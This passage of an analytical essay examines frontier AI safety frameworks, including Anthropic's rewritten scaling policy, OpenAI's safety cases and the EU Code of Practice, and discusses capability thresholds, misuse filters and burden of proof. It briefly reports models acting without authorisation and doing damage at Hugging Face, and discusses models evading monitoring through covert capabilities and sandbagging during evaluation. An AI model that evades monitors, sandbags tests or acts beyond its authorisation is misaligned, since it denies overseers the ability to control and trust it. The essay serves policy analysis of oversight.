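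OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in just under seven months. Anthropic took about as long to go from publishing its ASL-3 plan to releasing a model under it. If a developer starts building the next level's safeguards only when it reaches the current level, it may not finish in time. OpenAI's framework also has no level above Critical, so if a later model is much better at hacking than Astra, OpenAI can't respond by moving it up a category.

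Strong safeguards against misuse by users may not help with a model's own conduct, either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

### Arguing from safeguards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inability arguments from two alternatives. A developer can argue that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could cause it (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (an alignment argument).

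To prevent misuse, the developer needs refusals, monitoring and security that cover every way of accessing the model, and has to notice and fix any failure quickly.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help building a weapon. A filter stops 99% of them, and reviewers catch 90% of the rest in time, so one person gets through. If the trick that beats the filter also hides the conversation from the reviewers, ten people get through. The developer has to test the layers together, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that they fail independently. It also has to estimate how much harm one successful person could do, which again depends on what the model can do.

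A filter can work well and still not be applied to every chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the number of chats suggests. But testing how well the classifiers block requests would not have revealed the gap, because finding it required checking where they were switched on.

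Tests of safeguards have the same basic weakness as tests of ability, since failed attacks on a filter may show only that the testers weren't good enough. Anthropic has tried to measure how good its testers are. It pays outsiders bug bounties for finding ways past its classifiers, and it built an automated system to do the same work. Its goal was for the system to match or beat the combined findings of hundreds of bounty participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared the system with bounties that ran from April to September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October. This is good evidence about attackers like the participants but weaker evidence about a state's specialists. Anthropic had set the goal partly because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate.

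One advantage of safeguard tests over capability tests is that when an attack beats a filter, the developer can repair the filter and test it again. Better attacks make the next version stronger. By contrast, a developer can do little to restore the ceiling lost when a model passes a capability test. Safeguard tests stay useful as models improve, provided that the attackers doing the testing improve too.

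It is harder to argue that safeguards will prevent harm a model causes of its own accord, because they have to work against the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about this kind of harm. The first is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which matters because monitoring is of little use against a model that can reliably evade it. Several others concern known and unknown misalignment and the measures that would limit the damage, including monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes. An argument from safeguards can therefore include a narrower ceiling, on the model's ability to act unnoticed, and this ceiling needs the same kind of evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe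 from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying safety cases to training as well as release. Starting that early makes sense because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. But a safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because there is no finished model to examine. The developer has to forecast how capable the model will become, or test it repeatedly during training, and the safeguards have to hold even if the forecast is too low. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power, the industries OpenAI wants to match, can usually test a component to destruction before anyone depends on it.

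### Rewriting the policy

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with a looser arrangement. Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

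Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its preset capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and evaluation science was not able to establish whether some models had crossed them. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company might not be able to provide some of the protections for the highest levels, such as security against the best-resourced states. The lack of clear upper bounds therefore contributed to ending the rule, which depended on them.

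METR's original proposal had already included an escape clause that let a developer continue past its own red line. As Painter explained in 2025, a company could use the clause if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make matters worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, push for the state to intervene, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thought these duties needed much more detail.

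thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and sums up the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He does see some value in the regular reports and in the requirement that senior executives, the board and the company's oversight trust approve big advances. He also relays an objection that bears directly on measurement: if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, that is itself alarming. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason for more caution, and Anthropic responded by dropping the automatic consequence.

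Anthropic can fairly reply that a rule like "stop if the model crosses this line" is unclear when nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it, and that a company that expects to break a promise under competitive pressure does better to say so in advance. But the old policy was to apply the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. That was impossible only where the stricter safeguards didn't exist.

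Other companies have weakened their commitments too. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic's framework, in a version that predated the rewrite, scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company may relax its standards because another has, all of them can end up with lower standards than any would have chosen alone.

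Four revisions had followed by July 2026. Version 3.1 specified that the AI research threshold concerns the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its oversight body, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report lists new wording for both the weapons and research thresholds among the changes since the previous report. Each change may have been an improvement, but outsiders will still find it hard to tell whether a model is below a threshold that changes several times in half a year.

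### Anthropic's research threshold after November

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI progress below the factor of two at which the research threshold applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Even METR's later estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

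On 10 November, when it was about to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted by Zinner, based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model itself met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

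A forecast can trigger a decision earlier than a test can. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had in the past recognized such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

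Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, its plans at this point include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for threats from people and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not satisfactory by then. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. *Anthropic pushes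 next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects, and that Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company built a new model every 90 days and immediately used each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 16%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 67 to 100%.

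These steps are evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding rule. But they don't replace such a rule, because Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough for the company to resume.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

European law leaves less to the developer's discretion. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

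The Code requires precautions against sandbagging and at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes changing the computing budget, harness and tools, and training the model further. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could. A developer worried about misuse by a state programme therefore can't rely on tests of what a novice could achieve with a chat window.

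The Code's safety margin has to allow for the model improving after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full ability, and attackers getting around safeguards. The Code doesn't set a figure for this margin, so a company has to justify its own. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold, which serves much the same purpose as an expiry date on a ceiling.

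A saturated test could hardly meet these requirements as evidence that a model is below a dangerous level. When a model passes nearly everything, there is no margin left to measure, and extra elicitation can only raise its score. The developer could still comply without showing that the model is below that level, because the Code is about acceptable risk and safeguards count toward it. The developer could assume that the model has the dangerous ability and show that its safeguards are adequate. But if a company grades risk in tiers, the Code calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the company would still have to show that the model is below a higher tier.

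Saturated benchmarks could also make it easier for a company to qualify for reduced testing under the Code. A company can do less testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. The evidence for this includes scores on lightweight benchmarks that are no higher than the older model's. If both models score 98% on a saturated benchmark, they look equal even if the new one is far more capable. The Code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude saturated ones, but regulators would have to enforce that reading.

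### Who should have to prove it?

Under the Code, a developer has to establish that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. The alternative is to let the developer proceed unless someone else shows that the model is dangerous. The choice between these rules matters more now that many test results are inconclusive, because it can determine whether a model is released.

The developer has the models, the test records and the staff who know how to elicit abilities, and it earns the money from a release. Outsiders usually see less, and even METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. A regulator that had to prove from public information that a model was dangerous would often fail for lack of access, even when it was.

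Opponents of putting the burden of proof on the developer can point out that nobody can prove a model lacks an ability. A law that demanded proof would therefore amount to a ban, and the public would lose whatever good the model could do. A ban on careful companies might also leave AI development to careless ones. KTVU quotes Amodei as saying that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

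The objection about proof is sound, but few people demand proof. Aircraft makers show that a wing is unlikely enough to fail, without proving that it can never break. A developer could similarly be asked for a bounded claim about a particular kind of attacker, or for evidence about its safeguards. More evidence could be required when the potential harm is greater, for example when a model is suspected of helping with a plague rather than with petty fraud.

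The objection about competitors is stronger against a company's private promise than against a law. A company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer, but a law also applies to its domestic rivals. It doesn't bind foreign ones, but Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so American companies could delay for some time, though not indefinitely, without losing their lead.

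Anthropic has been on both sides of this question. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a draft bill the company shared with Congress seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. That would put most of the burden on the government. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its aggressive biology filters and its delay of Claude Mythos. In November he proposed that companies assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a frontier model, and that regulators be able to block training or release if those risks are unacceptable.

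That proposal makes the developer produce the evidence, but a regulator would still need a rule for inconclusive results. Existing laws don't always supply one. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can reduce its exposure to such a law by promising less. If the law let the developer decide what to promise but specified what happens when a test can't rule out danger, the company would benefit less from a vague framework and have more reason to improve its tests.
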